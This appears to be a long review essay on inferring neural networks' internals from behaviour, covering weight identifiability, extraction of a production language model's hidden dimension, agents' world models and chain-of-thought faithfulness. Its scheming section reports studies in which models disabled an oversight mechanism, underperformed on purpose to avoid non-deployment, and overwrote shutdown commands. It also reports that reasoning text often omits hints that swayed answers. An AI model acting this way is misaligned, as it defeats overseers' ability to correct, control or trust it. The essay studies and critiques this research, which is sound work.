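In 1994 Charles Fefferman proved a result of this kind for networks whose units apply tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, report that under a few mild conditions, two such networks that compute the same function have the same layout and the same weights, except that units in a layer may be in a different order and some signs may be reversed. The signs can differ because tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), so reversing the sign of everything that goes into a unit reverses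 its activation, and reversing its outgoing weights cancels the change.

Many networks use a simpler unit, the ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and passes positive ones on unchanged. With one input x, an incoming weight w, a constant b and an outgoing weight v, a single ReLU contributes

v × max(0, wx + b)

to the output. If w = 2, b = −4 and v = 6, the contribution is zero until x reaches 2 and then rises by 12 for each further unit of x. If w = 4, b = −8 and v = 3, exactly the same thing happens. At x = 5, for example, both versions give 36. In general, multiplying w and b by any positive number c and dividing v by c changes nothing:

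(v/c) × max(0, cwx + cb) = v × max(0, wx + b)

An observer who plots the output against x sees a flat line that turns upwards at x = 2. This kink marks the neuron's threshold, the point where wx + b = 0, so −b/w must be 2. The slope changes by 12 there, so v × w must be 12. The observer cannot tell whether w is 2 or 4, because the network gives the same outputs in both cases.

When a network has many inputs, each first-layer neuron produces kinks along a flat surface, and the tilt of the surface gives the relative sizes of the neuron's incoming weights. The surface for a neuron in a deeper layer bends where it crosses the surface of a neuron in an earlier one. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that the layout and weights of the hidden layers can be recovered from these tilts and bends, up to reordering and rescaling. The result applies to networks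 in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next, provided that the surfaces of connected neurons cross, and it excludes certain rare combinations of weights.

Rolnick and Körding also wrote a program that finds the kinks from a network's outputs alone. They tried it on small networks, some with random weights, some trained to recognise handwritten digits and some trained to memorise arbitrary labels for 1,000 random points. It recovered the first layer very accurately in networks of two, three and four layers. In two-layer networks it also recovered the second layer, apart from a small fraction of the weights in some cases. The result is a list of weights, which has the same form whether a network recognises digits or has memorised arbitrary labels, so someone would still have to work out the algorithm.

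The method also relies on testing any input and measuring the output precisely. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give a simple example of what can go wrong when the inputs are limited. Consider a network with one hidden neuron that computes

max(0, x + a) − a

for some positive number a. Whenever x is at least −a, the output is just x. An experimenter who tests only inputs of 1 or more will get the same results whatever a is, because no test reaches the threshold. Their own theorem rules this out by requiring every neuron's threshold to lie within the range of inputs tested. It also requires the outputs to match throughout that range, so agreement on a finite list of inputs is not enough.

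Networks with nearly the same outputs can have very different weights. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof that a series of networks can come ever closer to giving zero for every input while their weights grow without limit, even though a network whose weights are all zero gives exactly zero. An observer who can measure outputs to only a few decimal places may therefore be badly wrong about the weights.

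### The size of a hidden layer

Language models are much harder to reconstruct. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that the earlier methods do not work on these models, partly because their inputs are tokens, so an experimenter cannot increase an input slightly and look for a kink. The models are also far larger, contain other kinds of component and give outputs of limited precision. Even so, their outputs can reveal one fact about their design.

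A language model gives every token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. It calculates each score by multiplying the activations of its last hidden layer by a set of weights and adding up the results. Suppose that this layer has only two activations, a and b, and that the model scores three tokens as a, b and a + b. The scores vary from one prompt to the next, but the third is always the sum of the first two. If we plot each set of scores as a point in three dimensions, all the points lie on a plane.

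Real models work the same way on a larger scale. A model might have a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens but only 4,096 activations in its last hidden layer, so its scores vary in at most 4,096 independent ways. The number of independent ways, called the rank, equals the size of the layer as long as the activations and weights use its full width.

Carlini and colleagues used this idea to confirm that the hidden layers of ada and babbage, two older OpenAI models, are 1,024 and 2,048 units wide. They also recovered the last layer's weights, except for differences that don't affect the scores. OpenAI and Google have since changed their services to make this harder.

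Carlini and colleagues checked the method on six models with public weights. For five of them, the estimate was within one of the correct size. For GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, the estimate was 757, although the layer has 768 activations. They found that the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions. The method had measured the number of dimensions that affect the outputs, which in this case was slightly smaller than the number the engineers had built.

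Networks can have different inner layers and still produce the same outputs. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026), a preprint by the independent researcher Khilar, demonstrates this with toy networks whose outputs match to within rounding error. One method adds two neurons to a layer of 32. The two respond identically to every input but have opposite outgoing weights, so their contributions always cancel and the output doesn't change.

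In another of Khilar's examples, the inputs vary in only 8 of 64 possible directions, which leaves 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one part of the network free to change unnoticed. This does not conflict with Rolnick and Körding's theorem, which excludes cancelling neurons as a rare case and assumes the experimenter can try every input. It is an open question how much of a real language model is free in this way. But users can reach its inner layers only through text, so an experimenter cannot assume that every part gets used.

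### What a capable agent's choices reveal

These results recover facts about the system itself, whereas Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, recover facts about its surroundings. They consider an agent that chooses actions in an environment with finitely many states. Each action leads from one state to another with a fixed probability, and the agent can reach any state from any other. They define a world model as an approximate list of these transition probabilities.

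The agent receives a goal, which may have several steps in order, such as fetching a cup, filling it and bringing it to the table. The number of steps is the goal's depth. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal up to a given depth, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. For example, with a failure rate of 0.2, it succeeds at least 40% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent would achieve 50% of the time.

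Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy, meaning its choice of action for every goal and history, then determines an estimate of each transition probability. If the true probability is P and the agent achieves goals of depth n with failure rate δ, the estimate is wrong by at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose a robot opens a stiff door with probability P each time it pushes. A researcher offers it two ways to succeed. It can step left and then open the door at most k times in 25 pushes, or step right and then open it more than k times in 25 pushes. The first step commits the robot to one option, so it shows which one the robot is pursuing.

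When k is small, opening the door more than k times is the better bet. As the researcher raises k, a capable robot must eventually switch to the other option, and it does so when k is near the typical number of successes in 25 pushes. Dividing that value of k by 25 gives an estimate of P. The researcher needs to see only the robot's first step for each k, without waiting for it to push the door.

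This goal has a depth of 51, with one step for the first move and two for each push (getting to the door and getting the required result). If P is 0.5 and the failure rate is 0.2, the largest possible error is

√[2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / (50 × 0.8)] = √0.0125 ≈ 0.11

so the estimate must lie between about 0.39 and 0.61. The guarantee is cautious because it has to cover every case. Here we can calculate the robot's choices directly. With k = 11, the chance of at most 11 successes is about 34% and the chance of more is about 66%. The first is little more than half the second, so a robot with a failure rate of 0.2 can't afford to choose it. With k = 13 the odds are reversed. The robot must therefore switch at 12 or 13, which gives an estimate of 0.48 or 0.52.

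Greater depth improves the guarantee slowly. Reducing the error from 0.11 to 0.011 requires goals about 100 times as deep. The guarantee is particularly weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, at the same depth and failure rate as in the 0.11 case, the formula allows an error of 0.022, more than twice the probability itself. A very capable agent's policy can therefore reveal almost nothing about a rare accident.

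Richens and colleagues tested the idea in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random movement, then estimated the probabilities from the agents' choices alone. For queries with a maximum depth of 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The estimates were good on average even though every agent failed completely at some goals and so did not meet the theorem's condition. Because the agents had learned explicit models of the environment and planned with them, the experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model but does not test whether an agent trained without one would develop it.

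The theorem does not extend to myopic agents, whose goals concern only what happens immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's policy puts no limits on any transition probability. Suppose an agent's goal is to open a door, and one lever opens it 90% of the time and another 80%. The agent should pull the first lever, but it should do the same if the figures are 20% and 10%, so its choice doesn't reveal how likely either lever is to open the door. Longer goals are more informative because the number of successes over many attempts depends on the probability itself.

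*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) relaxes several of the assumptions. The original theorem requires an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation. Cifuentes allows random choices if the failure rate is below one half. The proof fails at one half because an agent that tossed a coin between the two options would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, without knowing anything about P. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler either-or goals are enough for agents that do not choose at random.

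The theorem also holds for agents that cannot see which state they are in, even if every state looks the same to them. After its first step, such an agent can do as well as possible on these goals by moving at random, because it will eventually reach the right state and take the right action. But it still needs information about the odds to make the right first choice.

Cifuentes points out that the result depends on stating goals in terms of the real states, so that an agent can achieve a goal without realising it. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent in a world where everything looked the same could perform perfectly without having any information about the probabilities. Penalising delay might also make the result false, since wandering at random is slow. The theorem may therefore guarantee very little for a robot with poor sensors and a deadline.

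### Does the agent contain a world model?

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", makes a similar-sounding claim. According to Richens and colleagues, its result, known as the good regulator theorem, actually shows that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must always respond to the same state with the same action. Conant and Ashby counted this fixed pattern of responses as a model, but the pattern could be the same action in every state, which nobody could use to predict the environment. The new theorem is much stronger because it gives the actual probabilities to within a stated error.

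The theorem also differs from one by the statistician Leonard Savage, who proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain rules of rationality chooses as if they had definite beliefs and desires. Richens and colleagues object that Savage's result doesn't show whether the beliefs are true. Someone could ascribe beliefs and desires even to an agent that acts at random. Instead of rationality, their theorem assumes success at a wide range of long tasks, which an agent is unlikely to achieve unless its choices reflect how the environment works.

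The theorem implies that any process that produces a capable agent of this kind, whether training or programming, must put information about the transition probabilities into it, unless the agent gets all its choices right by luck. Richens and colleagues infer that an agent can't be trained for long and varied tasks without learning a world model. This is right for agents and environments that meet their assumptions, if a world model is just information in a system about how its environment changes.

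Richens and colleagues say explicitly that the theorem does not show what the agent knows or that it uses the model for planning, though the paper's title can easily suggest such use. The theorem depends only on which actions the agent takes, so it holds for any mechanism that would choose those actions, including a sufficiently large look-up table.

A table covering every goal would be impossibly large, like Block's conversation machine, because the number of goals grows extremely fast with depth. But the proof uses only a few of these goals. An environment with 20 states and five actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 transition probabilities. With 25 either-or questions about each probability, the table needs 50,000 first steps. Another 400 entries could guide the agent to the right state by giving the next move from each state towards each target. Any laptop could store this table, and the researcher's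 method would recover the probabilities from it.

The probabilities would be in the table only in the sense that someone could calculate them from it. For each probability, 25 entries would switch from one option to the other at a point that gives the estimate. But the table would contain no estimate it could use for a goal outside its list. An agent that stored the number 0.5 and calculated the odds could give the same 25 answers and also plan for new goals. As with the adding machines, someone could tell the two apart by damaging them, because changing the stored number to 0.8 would alter the agent's answers for every k from 13 to 19.

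## What do behavioural tests show about how language models compute?

Some critics have described language models as close to look-up tables. According to Yetman, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote in 2020 that a language model "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs" to reply coherently to unfamiliar inputs. In 2021 Bender and other colleagues called a language model a system for "haphazardly stitching together" sequences of words from its training data.

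Yetman points out that the second description has two readings. It may mean only that a model combines tokens according to how they occur together in its training text. That is true, but it describes the model's task without specifying the algorithm. It could also mean that the model draws its outputs, with some randomness, from a stored table of sequences. This is a hypothesis about internal computation, and it predicts that the model will fail on inputs unlike its training data, just as an adding machine with 10,000 stored sums has no answer for 347 + 238.

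### Inputs that were not in the training data

Yetman relies on two experiments to argue that this prediction is false. The first used the board game Othello, in which a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on millions of game transcripts, which listed moves such as A4 and E6 but contained nothing about the board or the rules. At its best, the network chose a legal next move 99.99% of the time. Li and colleagues then trained it again on transcripts that excluded a quarter of all possible games, and tested it on games from the full set. It still made legal moves 99.98% of the time.

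A system that retrieved whole games would have failed on the missing quarter. The experiment is weaker evidence against a table that lists the legal moves for each position, because different orders of moves can lead to the same position, and so the missing games may have shared positions with games in the training data. But a network that receives only a list of moves has to work out the position before it can look anything up, and working it out is already more than retrieval. (Li and colleagues also found a record of the board in the network's activations, which is evidence of a different kind.)

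In the second experiment, from 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a GPT model 60 examples that paired a colour's name with its RGB code, three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue. The examples came from one part of the spectrum and the test colours from another. The right name was among the model's three most probable answers 34% of the time. The model might have memorised the codes from web pages, so Patel and Pavlick also "rotated" the colours, giving each name a new code but keeping the distances and directions between colours the same. The model scored 36%. When they shuffled the codes at random, which destroyed those relations, it scored 13%.

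Scores of 34% and 36% are low, but the difference between them and 13% suggests that the model used the relations between colours. If it had relied on memorised pairs of names and codes, rotating the colours should have lowered its score about as much as shuffling them did.

Yetman accepts that language models sometimes retrieve memorised text, and concludes only that this does not explain all of their behaviour. The experiments support this well, though both used systems that are now old and small. Yetman then argues that representations must explain the rest, because there is no other serious candidate. But there may be a rival explanation that nobody has thought of, a weakness that Stanford found in such arguments by elimination throughout the history of science.

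Some critics suggest that language models perform approximate retrieval, matching a new input to stored inputs that resemble it. Yetman illustrates the idea with a program that translates English words into French by comparing their pairs of letters. The program has stored *chat* for "cat" and *chaton* for "kitten". Given the new word "kitty", it matches the pairs *ki*, *it* and *tt* to "kitten" and correctly outputs *chaton*. Yetman replies that this program has representations too, since it stores features of words and compares new words with them.

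His reply succeeds against the claim that language models have no representations at all, but critics may care more about which features a model represents. The program would also translate "kitchen" as *chaton*, because "kitchen" shares *ki*, *it* and *en* with "kitten". To find out whether a model relies on surface features like these, a tester needs inputs for which the surface features and the meaning lead to different answers.

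Linguists have long used tests of this kind. One example is turning "The dog that can swim has eaten" into a question. A rule that moves the first auxiliary to the front gives "Can the dog that swim has eaten?", while a rule that follows the structure of the sentence gives "Has the dog that can swim eaten?" For a short sentence such as "The dog can swim", both rules give the same question. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, describe a 2018 experiment in which McCoy and colleagues trained networks to form questions and found that the networks had learned to move the first auxiliary. In 2025 Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a different training objective, and their models learned the structural rule, so the data alone did not determine which rule a network would learn.

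Futrell and Mahowald use results like these to argue against the view that models trained on strings of words can represent only the statistics of strings. They point out that people learn language from a stream of sound, yet nobody infers that people can represent only sounds. This is a good reply to the claim that such models could never represent anything more, but it does not show that they process language as people do. Some linguists who commented on the work objected that matching human behaviour at Marr's computational level does not justify conclusions about the algorithm.

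### Taxi routes and street maps

A high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence that a model has learned a game. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A move is illegal only if its column is full. On a board with 1,000 rows, a program that chose columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

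Moore found with his finite-state machines that it can take a long sequence of inputs to tell two states apart. For example, two street corners may both allow a driver to go north or east, and differ only in which turns are possible three blocks later. A test that checks one turn at a time will miss a model's failure to distinguish the two corners.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network used in most language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "N", "NE" and "E". One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks. Almost every next turn the models chose was legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible.

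Vafa and colleagues then looked at longer stretches of behaviour. They took pairs of routes that led to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead, so the same turns were legal after both. The shortest-route model treated the two routes alike in only 10% of cases, and the random-walk model in 50%. When they tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, they had to include streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. A few random errors would not explain this, because when they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan.

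Detours caused further failures. Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced a model's turn with the legal turn to which it had assigned the lowest probability. Without detours, the shortest-route model completed 99% of its trips, but it completed only 66% when each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, and 6% when the chance was 10%. The random-walk model was much less affected, completing 51% of trips even when the chance was 75%.

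Vafa and colleagues concluded that their models were very far from recovering the street map, but Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, disagree about the random-walk model. They examined that model's activations and could read off the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. When they altered the activations to move the taxi's recorded position, the model usually chose the turn that would be right from the new position. In all 146 of the route pairs they examined, the activations after both routes correctly recorded the shared intersection, including the 94 pairs whose routes the model had failed to treat alike.

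Beckmann and colleagues trace the bad turns to a weak signal for the taxi's position, which lets the signal for a different intersection interfere. This happens mainly on unfamiliar trips. In the test used to draw the map, the start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after each move, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the taxi test so that it no longer required longer-range planning than the training data, because failures of planning could look like errors in the map.

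This is strong evidence that incoherent routes need not come from an incoherent map, but the finding does not extend to every model. In the model trained on shortest routes, Beckmann and colleagues could read the position that accurately at only 12.7% of intersections. The original tests correctly ranked that model far below the random-walk model, although they could not show what was wrong with either.

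The disagreement is partly about what "recovering the map" means. Vafa and colleagues define it by behaviour, so that a model has recovered the map if it can generate all the legal routes and no others. The random-walk model fails by that definition, whatever its activations contain. If a world model is instead information inside a system about how its environment changes, the same network can have a fairly good world model and use it unreliably.

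### Orbits without Newton's laws

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), the question is whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns about the force. The network trained on ten million simulated sets of orbits and predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how well predictions fit, and 1 is a perfect fit.)

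Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict the force on a planet, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. Newton's law says that the force is

F = G × m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. The task was not impossible, because a simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led the program to Newton's law all five times.

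They also ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were advanced language models in 2025. Each model received a planet's position at 450 times and the size of the force at 10 of those times, and had to predict the force at the other 440. The prompt called the forces only "outcomes". Most of the answers were poor. All three models could presumably have stated Newton's law if asked, so the result is better evidence about whether they recognised where the law applied than about whether they had learned it.

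The results for the orbit network are good evidence that it did not store Newton's quantities in a form it could readily use for a new task. They are weaker evidence about how it predicted orbits, because fitting an ellipse to a planet's past positions is enough to predict its path without calculating the force. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found networks that seem to do this. They changed how the networks received positions, added noise during training and varied how many past positions each network could use. In networks given 100 positions, a linear formula could recover the ellipse's dimensions from the activations almost perfectly (R² about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). In networks given only two, a linear formula could recover the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse's dimensions less well.

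Force is not a surprising thing to find in the second kind of network. Over a short time step, a planet's next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose one coordinate of a planet was 1.00 and is now 1.10. Without a force, it would next be 1.20. If it is instead 1.17, the difference of −0.03 reflects the sun's pull. A network that is given only two positions and predicts the third accurately must make this correction somehow, so it almost has to compute something proportional to the force.

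The networks that saw 100 positions predicted more accurately, so an observer who assumed that the best predictor must have found the deepest law would have picked the wrong network. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network using forces would do better in situations unlike its training data. This is plausible for a planet pushed off its ellipse, but their orbit experiments did not test it.

### Competence and performance

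Yetman illustrates the gap between competence (the underlying ability) and performance with the example of a driver called Maha. Her partner asks her to collect their children from school on her way home, but she has never driven to the school from where she is. If she gets home with the children, she may have used a map, but she may also have tried every road in turn or had a habit of turning right that happened to lead her to the school. If she gets home without them, she may still have a perfect map but have found every road closed.

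Language models can succeed on a test without the competence it was expected to show. In 2019 McCoy and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model from Google, on a task that asked whether a second sentence followed from a first. BERT did well on common test sets, partly by using the rule that the second sentence follows if all its words appear in the first. By that rule, "the doctor paid the actor" implies "the actor paid the doctor". BERT failed when McCoy and colleagues tested it on sentences for which the rule gives the wrong answer.

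In 2024, Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But different clues can be equivalent. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" gives the same arrangement as "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3", so any further statement that contradicts one pair of clues contradicts the other. GPT-4 scored only 0.21 out of 1 on a test of whether it treated equivalent sets of clues alike, a failure that its perfect score on the puzzles did not reveal.

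Poor performance can be just as misleading. As Yetman notes, Patel and Pavlick's colour test accepted only exact matches to the expected name, so a model that answered "wine" for a colour listed as "dark red" would have earned no credit. The score of 34% may therefore understate what the model could do with colours.

A test can also require abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. Futrell and Mahowald discuss one in which Murphy and colleagues told language models to pretend that "glart" could mean a group of alien creatures or the action of pleasing, and asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" was grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald, who are professional linguists, were unsure of the answer, partly because the instructions leave unclear whether the verb takes an object. Many fluent speakers would do no better than a model that answered wrongly. Futrell and Mahowald add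 that a model may use one process to answer questions about grammar and another to produce ordinary sentences. A wrong answer would therefore be poor evidence that the model had not learned grammar.

### Tests for scheming

Inferring inner causes from behaviour is especially risky when the behaviour looks like a human plan. AI safety researchers define "scheming" as "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals", meaning goals that conflict with what people want. By 2025 several studies had reported that language models could scheme or already did. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) objected that many of these studies relied on anecdotes, lacked suitable control conditions and a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and described models in terms of beliefs and intentions without justification.

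Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare these studies with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a compound word, or just signed "water" and then "bird" because she saw both. Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that apes could learn language, recorded a chimpanzee called Nim at length and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting Nim. In Nim's longest "sentence", which had 16 signs, he repeatedly requested an orange. A chimpanzee could produce such a sequence by signing almost at random until food arrived.

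In one of the scheming studies, researchers told a model to pursue a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and added that nothing else mattered. The model then read that its developers had a conflicting goal and that it could disable a mechanism for overseeing it. Models sometimes disabled the mechanism. We would expect this from a model with a hidden aim, but also from one that follows an emphatic instruction too literally. Some studies also cite the reasoning that models write out before acting, though this reasoning may not reflect how they reach their decisions.

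Defenders of these tests can reply that a single clear case is enough to show that a model is capable of something, just as one correct proof shows that a mathematician can prove a theorem. They can also point out that some of the studies had controls. One compared a model's mathematics results with and without a warning that it would not be deployed if more than half of its answers were correct, and the model did worse with the warning. Finally, they can argue that a model that disables an oversight mechanism does the same damage whether it is pursuing a hidden aim or misreading an instruction.

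These are good reasons to run the tests and act on the results. They do not justify a claim about why the model behaved as it did, which matters for predicting what it will do next. A model that takes instructions too literally should stop disabling the mechanism once the instructions are written more carefully, whereas a model with a hidden aim might not. Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI systems could come to scheme, and distinguish a model's capability for an action from its propensity, its tendency to take the action without being told to. A single case may be enough to show a capability, but showing a propensity requires repeated trials under varied conditions.

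Literal obedience is a less convincing explanation of another result that Summerfield and colleagues describe. Models were told partway through a series of mathematics problems that they were about to be shut down. Some overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to. But a model with a strong tendency to finish tasks might do this without any aim of staying switched on. Researchers could try to separate the two explanations by announcing the shutdown after the last problem, when the model has nothing left to finish.

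## Are a model's own explanations evidence of how it computes?

Unlike a sealed adding machine, a language model can answer questions about itself. A tester who wants to know why a model disabled an oversight mechanism can ask the model or read the reasoning it wrote before acting. Both the answer and the reasoning are model outputs, so they need checking like any other behavioural evidence.

The right way to check a model's explanation depends on how the model produces it. An explanation that follows an answer is reliable only if it depends on the steps that produced the answer. Suppose an adding machine shows 85 for 47 + 38 and then prints a note that it carried a 1. A machine that looks up sums in a table could print the same note without carrying anything, if its builder had stored a note beside each answer.

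Another machine might print the note first and scan it back in before adding the tens. The note then serves as the carry, and a tester can check this by changing the 1 to a 0 and seeing whether the answer drops to 75. A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, can work the same way because each token becomes part of the input for the next.

A third machine might have a lamp labelled "carry". To find out whether the lamp indicates a carry, someone would have to open the case, force a carry and see whether the lamp comes on. A model's claims about its current internal state need a similar test.

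### Explanations after the fact

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) argues that people often explain their choices without knowing what caused them. In one study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

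In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon". Learning the pairs doubled the chance of a related answer to a later question, from 10% to 20% on average. For example, students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. They remembered the pairs, but explained their answers by saying, for instance, that their mothers used Tide.

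Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people work out what could plausibly have caused their response and report that, so their explanations are correct when the real cause is also the obvious one. They had 152 students read a passage from a novel in which a baby drowns, with or without a description of her messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the passage's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who read it said it increased the impact. Students who read the version without it predicted almost the same effect. An explanation that outsiders can also give is not evidence of special access to the cause.

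These studies leave open the possibility that people can sometimes report their mental processes accurately, as Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged. They also acknowledged that some of the passers-by may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Nisbett and Wilson questioned people after they had responded. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, contrasts their position with that of Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who had more confidence in what people say while still working on a problem.

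Language models learn from text in which people explain themselves, so they can produce plausible explanations that don't match their own computation. A model can describe carrying a one, for example, even when it adds by a different method. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, cite an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. This suggests that the first model had some information about itself that the second lacked, though a model could predict its answers correctly and still be wrong about how it reaches them.

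### The hint test

A chain of thought is "faithful" if it accurately states what influenced the answer. Many researchers have taken this for granted: *Chain-of-thought is not explainability*, listed by Oxford's AI governance group as *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025), counted 16 medical AI papers out of 42 that treated such text as a way of interpreting a model. The usual test, which grew out of experiments by Turpin and colleagues in 2023, has four steps:

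1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. If the answer changes to the hinted option, conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues ran this test with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their test Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so 39% of the time. When further training made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned this less than 2% of the time. A hint may affect the answer without passing through the text, or it may slant the written reasoning without being mentioned there. In both cases, someone who relied on the text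 would miss a cause of the answer.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions. Models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases across the five kinds of hint that added text to the question, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 70% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 36% of those presented as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation.

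These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. One of Young's methods searched the text for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of language models. The other asked Claude Sonnet 4 in every case whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For hints about a professor's opinion, the first method gave a rate of 97% and the second gave 54%, perhaps because a text can mention the professor and then argue for the answer on other grounds. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader criterion and possible updates to the model.

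Models reveal less in their final answers than in the reasoning before them. In a rough keyword count, about 88% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, compared with 29% of the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress any mention of it. A simpler explanation is that they have learned to give short answers that leave out the working.

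The third step of the test can also fail, because a model that guesses among four options will pick the hinted one a quarter of the time without using the hint. When that happens, a chain of thought that doesn't mention the hint is accurate. But guessing cannot explain all the evidence. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning without planted hints, including cases where a model gave different arguments for the same answer to two contradictory questions.

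All these tests compare outputs with other outputs. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites a remark by Parcalabescu and Frank that existing faithfulness tests can be seen as measuring the consistency of a model's outputs rather than its inner workings. The hint test can show that an explanation omits a cause of the answer, but an explanation that passes may still misdescribe the steps from the hint to the answer.

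### Reasoning that a model has to write down

Some problems are too hard for a model to solve in a single run of the network, so it has to write down intermediate results and use them in later runs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It argues that a model doesn't need to write about a hint that simply gives the answer as A, but does if the hint takes work to decode.

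To test this, METR used difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which made guessing impractical, and kept only those that a model had failed on all ten attempts. It then supplied clues of varying difficulty. One was an email that gave the answer as four more than the solution to a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta. METR also measured how often each model could decode each clue without writing anything first.

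In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not decode silently, METR found only three in which the model's text plausibly neither showed the decoding steps nor mentioned the clue. A text needed to do only one of these to pass, and models did not reliably say that they were using a clue, even when it was hard. In METR's invented example, a model works through the right calculation but says that the numbers came from a dream. Its text is good evidence about the calculation but not about where the numbers came from.

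The experiment's design partly guarantees this result, because a model that cannot decode a clue without writing must do part of the calculation in its text. The models could have written that part in a form nobody could read, but the experiment shows that they usually did not. METR also used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and acknowledges that this may have made them mention the clues more often.

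A chain of thought that doesn't mention a clue can still show that the model used one. METR gave OpenAI's o3 each problem and chain of thought, but not the clue. o3 recognised 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. Detection probably works because a model that cannot solve a problem unaided also cannot write a convincing solution to it.

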